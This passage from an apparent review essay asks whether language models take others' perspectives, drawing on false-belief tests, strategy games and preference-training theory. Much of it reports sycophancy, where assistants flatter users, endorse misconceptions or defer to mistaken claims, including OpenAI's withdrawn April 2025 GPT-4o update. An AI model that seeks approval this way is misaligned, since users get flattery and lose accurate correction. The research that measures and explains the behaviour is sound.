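|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (base model) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| PaLM (base model) | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Flan-PaLM (PaLM with instruction tuning) | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 94.3% |
| People | 90.4% | 97.5% |

GPT-4 did about as well as people overall, even though people were scored on their majority answer to each statement, and a majority usually does better than a typical member of the group. With six layers, GPT-4 scored 93% and people 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. With five, people were clearly ahead, scoring 98% to GPT-4's 82%.

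PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the most useful pair for the second argument. They are the same size and learned from the same text, so Flan-PaLM's 25-point gain on questions about characters' minds must come from tuning. But Flan-PaLM had only instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of rewarding preferred replies. Tuning also raised the score on questions about facts by 34 points. PaLM seems to have had trouble with the true-or-false format itself, since it answered "true" 73% of the time when the question offered "true" first and 47% when it offered "false" first. Tuning may have taught the model to answer true-or-false questions, letting it show that it already understood the characters. GPT-3.5 also had instruction tuning, but it did no better than chance on questions about minds.

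### Whether base models had a fair test

A more general weakness of the early comparisons is that the tuned and untuned models also differed in other ways. In van Duijn and colleagues' study, the tuned group included the largest models and GPT-4, which was newer than most of the rest. The groups also had different instructions, with tuned models answering questions much like those the children saw and base models completing sentences such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". One pair, Falcon-7B and its tuned version, was matched in size, and the tuned version failed every second-order Sally–Anne question while the base model did not. Falcon was the smallest model in the study, so this result is weak evidence about large assistants, but it doesn't fit the second argument.

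Those who hold that base models understand other minds can reply that asking questions is a poor test, since a base model may continue a question instead of answering it. Van Duijn and colleagues found that base models went off track so often that the researchers had to supply the correct answer before asking the models to explain it. They suggest that base models may know more than the tests showed. Sap and colleagues' results support this. GPT-3 scored 45% on SocialIQA when they compared the probabilities it gave to the answers, but did no better than chance (33%) when it had to reply with the letter of the right one.

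This reply helps the first argument more than the second. If a base model scores low because it has trouble answering questions, it may still have learned to track beliefs from text. But then the jump in its score after tuning is weaker evidence that tuning taught it anything about people. The second argument could still hold in van Duijn and colleagues' version, in which tuning teaches a model to apply what it knows. A before-and-after comparison can separate this from simply learning to answer questions only if it uses a format that both versions of the model can handle.

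### Using a prediction to choose a move

The most recent evidence concerns functional theory of mind, in which a model has to act on what it infers. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026; data from August to October 2025) reports an experiment in which people and models played two games against computer opponents. In one, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The player is always the employee and does best by anticipating the employer, which is difficult because the computer employer also takes account of what the player expects it to do.

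Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 averaged 0.53 points a round, close to the 0.55 that people averaged. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.37 and shirked in about 95% of rounds. When Sohail and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average rose to 0.56. With the same instruction, DeepSeek's model rose from 0.36 to 0.50, still below people. GPT-5 didn't need the instruction because it already reasons before it answers.

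The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with meaningless letters in place of the usual names so that models could not rely on familiar patterns. Players faced three opponents that reasoned at different depths about the player's next move. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly while GPT-5's improved. DeepSeek's model scored below people overall, and its results fell sharply against the more sophisticated opponents.

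This is stronger support than a correct answer about Sally, because the players had to keep revising their expectations and act on them. But a model can earn more without reading its opponent well. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more in the inspection game when it had to predict first, although its predictions were right less often than chance. The games also reward outwitting an opponent, whereas an assistant talking to the daughter has to work out what would help her, with far less feedback. Since every model in the study had already been through post-training, the results cannot show whether GPT-5 learned its skill from text, preference training or practice at reasoning.

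## The case that rewarding approval does not teach perspective-taking

Preference training rewards any reply that people approve of, whereas the argument that it favours understanding the user assumes that people approve only of replies that suit them. If one reply pleases most people, or if a user has already said what they want to hear, an assistant can earn the reward without working out anything about the person. On this view, preference training teaches whatever habits tend to win approval, and perspective-taking may not be the easiest of them to learn.

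### One prompt, two kinds of reader

Suppose that 60% of the people who ask an assistant about atrial fibrillation are novices who want a plain explanation, and 40% are experts who want a comparison of drugs. They all type the same words. Each sees a plain reply and a technical one and picks the one they want. When the developers pool these choices, the plain reply wins 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts gaps between scores into win rates, the preference model fits the data best if the plain reply scores higher by

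ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If training maximizes only the score, the best policy is to give everyone the plain reply, which suits 60% of them. The penalty for drifting from the starting model leads the trained model to mix the two replies instead. If the starting model gives each reply half the time, the trained model gives the plain reply 60% of the time with λ at 1 and 98% of the time with λ at 0.1. Novices and experts get the same mixture at every setting because their prompts are identical. The 60/40 mixture suits only 52% of people, fewer than the plain reply alone.

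Skill at perspective-taking can't help here, because the message contains no evidence about who wrote it. The assistant could ask, but judges may rate a reply lower if it asks a question instead of answering.

Now suppose that 90% of the experts use the word "anticoagulation" in their message, and only 10% of the novices do.

| | Novices (share of all askers) | Experts (share of all askers) | Gap in score | Best reply |
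|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message contains the word | 6% | 36% | 1.79 in favour of technical | Technical |
| Message does not | 54% | 4% | 2.60 in favour of plain | Plain |

The training objective has not changed, but the best policy now suits 90% of people. The preference model has to take the word into account to predict their choices, and the assistant has to do the same to earn the highest reward.

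A weaker cue might make no difference. Novices outnumber experts by 1.5 to 1, so the technical reply is the better response to the word only if experts are more than 1.5 times as likely as novices to use it. If half of the experts and 40% of the novices used it, most of its users would still be novices, and the plain reply would still be the better response whether or not someone used the word.

Even when a prompt contains a strong cue, training may reward a model for responding to the cue without understanding the person. Suppose a woman copies "anticoagulation" from her father's discharge letter without knowing what it means. A model that has only learned to answer that word with a technical reply will fail her, even if it suits 90% of people. To do better, it would have to work out why she used the word. Training rewards this only if the comparisons include enough people in her position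 and the judges choose as she would.

The objective therefore rewards perspective-taking only when people want different replies, their messages contain evidence of what they want, and the obvious signs mislead often enough that a simple rule does clearly worse. Some real requests for help meet these conditions and others don't, so we can't tell from this argument alone what assistants have learned.

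### What pooled comparisons add up to

In the version without the cue, the reader's expertise is hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as any information that affects people's choices but is missing from the preference model's input. Other examples are a judge's mood and the instructions the judge was following.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when the Bradley–Terry method combines choices made in different hidden contexts, its fitted scores rank the replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is its average probability of being chosen over another reply. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of replies equally likely to come up.

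This rule can give odd results. Suppose a third reply, the mixed one, starts simply and ends with the drug comparison. Novices rank the replies plain, mixed, technical, and experts rank them in the reverse order. The developers then add a rambling technical reply. Novices rank it last, and experts rank it third, ahead of only the plain reply.

| Reply | Average chance of winning, three replies | Average chance of winning, four replies |
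|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 50% | 67% |
| Technical | 40% | 60% |
| Rambling technical | – | 13% |

The mixed reply now ranks first, although 60% of people still prefer the plain reply to it and nobody has changed their mind about the original three replies. An assistant can therefore learn to say different things depending on which other replies the developers happened to collect.

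Pooling also discards how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. If hearing about the grant is worth 10 points to each of the poorer 20% and minus 1 point to each of the others, mentioning it is worth 1.2 points on average. But answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

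The ranking does match average benefit if hidden context affects people's judgements of every reply in the same way, as random lapses of attention might. But the researchers proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

They also developed a preference model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single number. They tested it on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, without indicating which instructions the judges had followed. When they trained it on only one kind of comparison, the conversation and reply accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. When they trained it on both, the figure fell to 53%. A preference model can therefore detect that people disagree about a reply, but it still needs evidence from the conversation to identify which sort of person is asking.

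### Agreement as a way to win approval

When a user states an opinion, an assistant can easily win approval by agreeing. It does not need to understand why the user holds the opinion or what could happen if they act on it. Sycophancy has therefore become the main test of whether training on approval teaches shortcuts.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, which are now obsolete. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user said its answer didn't seem right and asked if it was sure.

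To find out whether judges had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 label the replies in 15,000 of Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons on 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the judges' choices from these labels with 71% accuracy. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Judges also favoured truthful replies.

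In a further test on 266 common misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the endorsements, which another preference model had picked as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually won, but they still lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery cannot explain their errors. They also could not look anything up, and their errors suggest that persuasive writing misled them.

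More recent work finds a weaker preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic. In three sets of human comparisons, they graded how agreeable the replies were and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Comparisons | Who chose | Chosen reply more agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
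|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (from Bai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. This undermines the simple explanation that people just like flattery, but not the worry that models learn shortcuts. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, data full of correct claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. The large gap for Chatbot Arena also shows that the results depend heavily on who judges and in what setting.

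### When optimisation amplifies agreement

The effect of a small bias in the scores depends on how optimisation acts on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition for this effect in the idealised case. The condition compares averages of e^(score/λ) over the starting model's replies to a prompt containing a false belief. Training makes agreement more common if the average is higher among replies that agree than among replies that correct the user, and rarer if it is lower.

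The size of the effect depends on the starting model. If every agreeing reply scores half a point more than every correcting one, and λ is 0.5, a model that agreed half the time before training will agree 73% of the time afterward. A model that agreed only 2% of the time, because it was confident of the facts, will rise to about 5%.

The researchers then used public preference models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many factual questions on which the user was mistaken. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. This may explain why some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell when Sharma and colleagues optimised against Claude 2's preference model. Sharma and colleagues also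 found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so preference training cannot be its only source.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, because that person may share the misconception. They have not tested this. If they are right, developers face a difficult choice of judge, because the writer knows best what the message meant and what would help, but may also be the most easily swayed by agreement.

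Replacing people with AI judges may not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 attractive-sounding values, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Under the instructions for "social harmony", a model scored higher for avoiding corrections, even when the user was wrong. Under those for "supportiveness", it scored lower for challenging the user's position. The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model using these instructions, and other copies using instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. The first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The difference is small, but it went the same way for all 20 values. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions. Grading a model on supportiveness can therefore train it to agree more without teaching it to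 understand what support a person needs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

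The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

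This fits the sceptics' argument well, since users approved of behaviour that was not in their interests and the company's measurements reflected their approval. However, it is hard to isolate the effect of rewarding approval because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and acknowledged that no single default personality could suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. This is another example of the pooling problem, because the ratings came from people with different needs and the update changed the default behaviour for everyone.

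### Informing and pleasing

Pleasing someone can require understanding them. If a friend asks about a cake you thought was terrible, you need some idea of how they will take your words to answer kindly. In *Inside you are many wolves*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how language models handle such situations, using a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people.

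In its simpler form, a speaker chooses the remark with the highest value of

φ × informativeness + (1 − φ) × kindness

Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the speaker's true rating. Kindness is the average rating the listener infers. The number φ sets the balance between the two, from 0 for a speaker who cares only about kindness to 1 for one who cares only about informativeness.

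Suppose the cake deserves one star. If the speaker calls it "terrible", the listener has an 80% chance of inferring one star, and the average inference is 1.2 stars. If the speaker calls it "not amazing", the chance falls to 30% and the average rises to 2.2. With these made-up numbers, the speaker will say "terrible" if φ is above about 0.5 and "not amazing" if it is lower. In the full version, the speaker also cares about how they come across, and φ becomes the balance they want to seem to have.

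Murthy and colleagues gave models scenes like this one and worked out which values best explained their choices. In an earlier study, people had values of 0.49 when told to be informative, 0.37 when told to be kind and 0.36 when told to be both. Reasoning models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all since superseded, leaned about 0.2 further towards informing than their counterparts without reasoning. Some of these pairs were different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

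The researchers also preference-trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using two sets of comparisons and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Models trained on Bai and colleagues' comparisons gave more weight to kindness than those trained on a synthetic set, but the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the data or method. With reinforcement learning, φ ended near 0.7 in every case. None of the models in the study clearly showed the pattern the researchers would expect of a sycophant, which is to appear kind while giving little weight to informing or to actual kindness.

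These results are evidence against the idea that preference training inevitably pushes models towards pleasing people, but they are weaker evidence about perspective-taking. The mathematical model treats all listeners as enjoying a higher rating equally, so it cannot distinguish a speaker who knows that a particular friend wants blunt advice before a competition from one who doesn't. It also describes which remarks a language model chooses, and a language model could choose them by habit without predicting how anyone will react.

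### Reading the user or following a stated opinion

A skilled human flatterer pays close attention to what someone wants to hear. If assistants do the same, their sycophancy would be evidence that they can take a user's perspective but use the ability badly. It would be very weak evidence of this ability if they only repeat opinions the user has stated.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, lean towards the second view. They observe that human flatterers often take the initiative, for example by steering a conversation towards something they can praise, whereas assistants mostly wait until the user has made a position or feeling explicit. They contrast both behaviours with empathy, which includes grasping how things look to the other person. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment on this point.

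Even when a model agrees with a false claim, its internal activity can distinguish that claim from a true one. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with a correct claim and when it agreed with one it had enough knowledge to reject, such as 18 − 12 = 5. The two kinds of agreement looked almost the same in the network's early layers but were clearly distinct by the middle layers, and the researchers could increase or reduce either one with little effect on the other. Praise was separate from both. But a model could distinguish correct arithmetic from incorrect arithmetic without representing anything about the user.

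The best evidence that models respond to the person comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written for fictional users. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Since the user's claim stayed the same, the models cannot have been reacting only to the stated opinion. They also agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

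So models can pick up signs of who the user is and how welcome a correction would be. But the researchers had written each message to fit its user, so the profile result may have arisen because a matching profile made the claim seem more credible. Even if the models did judge what these users wanted to hear, they used that judgement to withhold a correction the users needed.

Sycophancy can be hard to distinguish from considerate behaviour. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose calling a reply sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply moves towards it, and this makes the reply less accurate or less critical. Suppose a woman writes that she is terrified because atrial fibrillation means her father is having a heart attack. Acknowledging her fear would not make a reply sycophantic under this definition, but comforting her without correcting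 her mistake would, although it might win her approval. Good perspective-taking would recognise both her fear and the false belief that causes it.

### Deference as a habit of updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad question whether factual sycophancy has much to do with approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), they argue that models revise their answers in response to many kinds of information in a conversation, and that deferring to a mistaken user is one case of this. Such revision is usually useful, since a good assistant should change its answer when someone supplies a missing fact. The model errs when it gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

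Researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added to each question a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied the claim's source.

- Experts, reference works and other apparently credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than users did.
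- When the researchers stated how often a source had been right in the past, models followed more accurate sources more often.
- When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer more often sided with the source.
- Models were about as likely to follow the user's mistake when told that only a private grader would see the answer as when told that the user would see it.

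The private grader provides the most direct test of the approval account. A model that agreed in order to please the user should have agreed less when the user would never know. The researchers checked separately that the models understood who would see their answers. Still, a model that learned to agree because it pleased people could keep agreeing when there is nobody to please. Unsupported claims also influenced the models more when they came from the user than from a neutral third party, so training on approval may have had some effect.

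If the updating account is right, reducing sycophancy may also make a model stubborn. In a comparison where some suggested answers were correct, Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. But Opus 5 followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user reduced the influence of other sources too.

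To look for a shared mechanism, the researchers identified 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in each of two small open models, about one weight in ten million, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, including on new questions and wordings, and did about as well as before on general tests. They also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, although the researchers had not used such examples to choose the weights. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the weights it found were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to share only part of their mechanism.

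This makes factual sycophancy weaker evidence for either side of the dispute about perspective-taking. A model may give in to mistaken users for reasons other than pleasing them, so its error doesn't show that it has judged what the user wants. The error also doesn't show that preference training taught the model to seek approval, since the study did not compare models before and after that training. Giving more weight to better-informed sources is a simple judgement about what others know, but the prompts in these experiments usually stated or strongly implied how reliable the source was.

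The account may not extend beyond factual questions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise for a user's work or uncritical support for a user's moral views. Training on approval remains a plausible cause of these two behaviors, which are closer to the faults of the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

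## Whether test scores show reasoning about other minds

A model may answer that Sally will look in the basket because it has worked out what she believes, or because it has learned that the answer is the original place when one character leaves and another moves something. Both methods give the same answer to the usual story, so researchers have altered the story to make the answers differ. Some have also looked inside the network to see how it reaches its answer.

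### The transparent bag

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) alters Kosinski's story about Sam and the mislabelled popcorn. The bag still contains popcorn and is still labelled "chocolate", but it is now clear plastic, so anyone can see the contents. Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label. The model then completes a sentence about what she believes is in the bag.

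In the original story, Sam can't see inside the bag, so the label is her only evidence and she should believe it. When the bag is clear, she can see the popcorn, so she should conclude that the label is wrong. The contents and the label are the same in both versions, and Sam reads the label in both, so the right answer changes only because of what she can see.

GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. It did better on a sentence about what Sam loves eating and is delighted to have found, giving "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. But an accidental double space in the prompt made "chocolate" the more likely answer again. The extra space should have made no difference if the model had been working out what Sam could see.

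Other changes had similar effects. GPT-3.5 still favoured chocolate when Sam could not read (98%), when a friend she believed had told her about the popcorn (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In another story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that *Mark* thinks the cat is in the basket.

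Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. He gives the example of a machine that gets easier multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, which would suggest that it had only memorised the easier answers.

### Shortcuts and stories built to mislead

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, expanded Ullman's examples into a larger test of whether language models were also relying on cues. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on the standard moved-object stories. When the containers were transparent, or the object was *on* them instead of *in* them, it scored 0%. An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two changes, respectively. The percentages are rough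 because the test had only 73 moved-object examples. Still, GPT-4 did better than the older model on the standard story and worse on versions where the standard answer is wrong, as one would expect if it had learned the standard answer more firmly.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people seldom write down the obvious, so training data contains few stories in which someone sees popcorn and believes it is popcorn. Second, training a model to be helpful may teach it to treat every detail in a story, such as a label, as important. If so, post-training would have made this kind of perspective-taking worse. They did not test this second idea, and the models they compared differed in many other ways.

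Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated the search for hard stories. Their program records where everything is and what each character knows as characters enter rooms, move things and talk. A character may watch in secret, or miss an event while looking at a phone. The program builds each story a few actions at a time, questions the model under test, and prioritizes extending the stories on which the model does badly. These records also supply the correct answers, and a human check of 100 questions agreed with 99% of them.

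The much-quoted scores of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B come from a search designed to find failures, and each is the score on that model's worst type of story. In random samples of belief questions from the stories the search found for each model, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%.

About half of the questions had the same answer whichever character they concerned, so a model could answer them by following events alone. GPT-4o did worse on these (37%) than on questions where the characters' beliefs differed (58%), so much of its trouble was with following the story. An assistant that loses track of an object can't say where people think it is, but it would have the same trouble tracking the object in a story without people.

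### Reasoning models on altered stories

All of those models are now obsolete. In January 2026, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, by de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, reported results for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on Ullman's changes. Newer models may have been trained on Ullman's stories, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. A model got full credit for a correct answer with a correct explanation, and half credit for coming close or for correcting itself when asked why. For each change, the scores below are averages over two questions.

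| Change to the story | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misleading label** | | | | | |
| Container is transparent | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Label tells the person nothing | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A trusted friend reveals the contents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The person wrote the label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
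| **Moved object** | | | | | |
| Containers are transparent | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Object is on, not in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone tells the person of the move | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The models handled most of the changes that GPT-3.5 had failed on, including the transparent container with a misleading label. But no model fully solved the moved-object story with transparent containers, and all scored zero when the object was on the containers.

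In one of those stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the model erred because the problem requires picturing the room, which people do without noticing and a language model has to replace with a chain of inferences. They think this is more likely than the model having simply recognised a familiar type of story, but Claude's summary fits either explanation.

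They also think the models already had most of the ability and that reasoning made them use it more reliably. In one question, Jake had put toys in a box and written "nike shoes" on it himself. With reasoning off, Claude said Jake would believe the box held shoes. When asked why, it reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake knew what he had put in. But two questions per change are too few to measure how much reasoning helps.

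De Haan and colleagues reproduce some older results that are less encouraging. On reworded Sally–Anne stories, OpenAI's o3-mini got 62.5% of false-belief questions right at its lowest reasoning effort and 99.5% at its highest. But as effort increased, its score on questions about characters who were *not* mistaken fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. It increasingly treated characters as mistaken even when they were not. The larger o1 improved with more effort on questions about characters who were not mistaken, but never got half of them right.

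*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than their non-reasoning counterparts, and that making o3 and o4-mini reason for longer lowered their scores. DeepSeek R1 scored much higher on one set of nested-belief stories when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so some of its errors came from the test's format.

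A broader test, *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), suggests that current models are weakest at judging what another person perceives. It tested 22 models on more than 8,000 questions of 46 types. Accuracy on the older types clustered near 90–100%, and GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80% overall. On questions about what another person perceives, the median was about 20%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they might do better if they could reason first. Still, these questions resemble the stories that the reasoning models got wrong, because both depend on what someone can see from where they are.

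### When a failure is about something else

Ullman called these alterations trivial, which assumes that people would pass. In a 2024 study by James Strachan and others, people also did worse on altered versions. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, acknowledge this result but note that the models did significantly worse than the people. A drop in a model's score after a change is therefore not enough to show that it lacks theory of mind, and researchers need to compare it with the drop in people's scores.

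A model may also fail because it lacks ordinary knowledge. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find out what made it difficult. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Hu and colleagues argue that a person who didn't know what "transparent" meant would make the same mistake, and that nobody would conclude from this that the person can't attribute beliefs.

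Presenting the false-belief task as a written story may also mislead. Children usually watch the task acted out with dolls, where a label is one of many things they can see. In a written story, the label appears because someone chose to mention it, so a cooperative reader assumes there was a reason.

These objections are strong if the aim is to isolate the attribution of beliefs, but weaker if the aim is to find out whether an assistant can take someone's perspective, which includes working out what the person can see. An assistant helping someone with a fuse box over the phone needs to know which switches the caller can see with the cover closed. If it gets this wrong, it doesn't matter to the caller whether the mistake was in reasoning about the cover or about the caller's mind.

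### Matching answers or matching the computation

Hu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the difference between matching people's answers and matching the computation that produces them. Most researchers who report that models succeed have compared answers, while most who report that models fail have used altered stories to probe the computation, so both groups may be right.

Psychologists test whether an animal recognises its reflection by putting a red dot on its forehead and showing it a mirror. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself. The test can still be useful for animals, because nobody programmed them to do this. Likewise, a false-belief story could be a good test for children but a poor one for a model trained on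 thousands of such stories.

Altering the test stories again solves this problem only temporarily. If developers train a model on each story it fails, its score rises even if its method stays the same. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing open models, which outsiders can keep fixed. They also favour tests built around the general computation that theory of mind requires.

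*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests for a "theory" in the literal sense, a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. The model doesn't have to resemble the human one, but it should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, work in any setting, and give predictions that agree with its explanations.

In the first setting, a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about the contents and may dislike one of the fruits. He should open the box unless he believes it holds only fruit he dislikes. Across all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that used all the relevant information. The task was easy, though, because the correct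 answer was "box" 85% of the time.

In the second setting, Jason is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each may be action, romance or both. Waiting replaces walking, so every fruit problem has an exact counterpart with the same logical structure. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would mean a perfect match. When it made inferences from an action, those about beliefs correlated fairly well between the settings (0.78), but those about desires hardly did (0.18).

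In their last check, Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's inferences from actions to preferences with its predictions from preferences to actions in the same setting. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes oranges, it should also predict that a Jason who dislikes oranges will walk to the basket. The two sets of answers fell short of the near-perfect agreement that the researchers expected from any causal model.

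This is better evidence about the model's method than a handful of trick stories, because it covers every combination and doesn't require the model to reason as people do. However, the researchers tested only one model, GPT-4o, in November 2024, and it did not reason before answering. They also compared it with rules rather than people, who might also judge an 85-minute wait differently from a short walk.

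More recent work also finds that models can answer correctly while misunderstanding what characters believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) describes a story in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but still get wrong what Bob thinks *Alice* believes. The researchers therefore had models list all the relevant beliefs in 895 stories. The best model scored 62% on a measure that penalises both missing and surplus beliefs. Models did better at classifying beliefs already listed for them, with a top score of 86%, but had trouble judging who had access to which information. The reference lists came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements with that model. The researchers chose it after comparing candidate models with human annotations of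 21 stories.

### Swapping parts of the network

Researchers can examine a model's method more directly by interfering with it. Sahin and colleagues did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers with 40 attention heads in each. An attention head is a small unit that gathers information from earlier words and passes it on. To find out what a head contributes, the researchers took these steps:

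1. They gave the model one story and recorded the head's output at the last word of the prompt.
2. They gave it a second story that differed in one chosen respect.
3. They ran the second story again with the recorded output in place of the head's own, leaving the other heads' outputs at that layer alone.
4. They measured how far the model's preference moved from one answer to the other.

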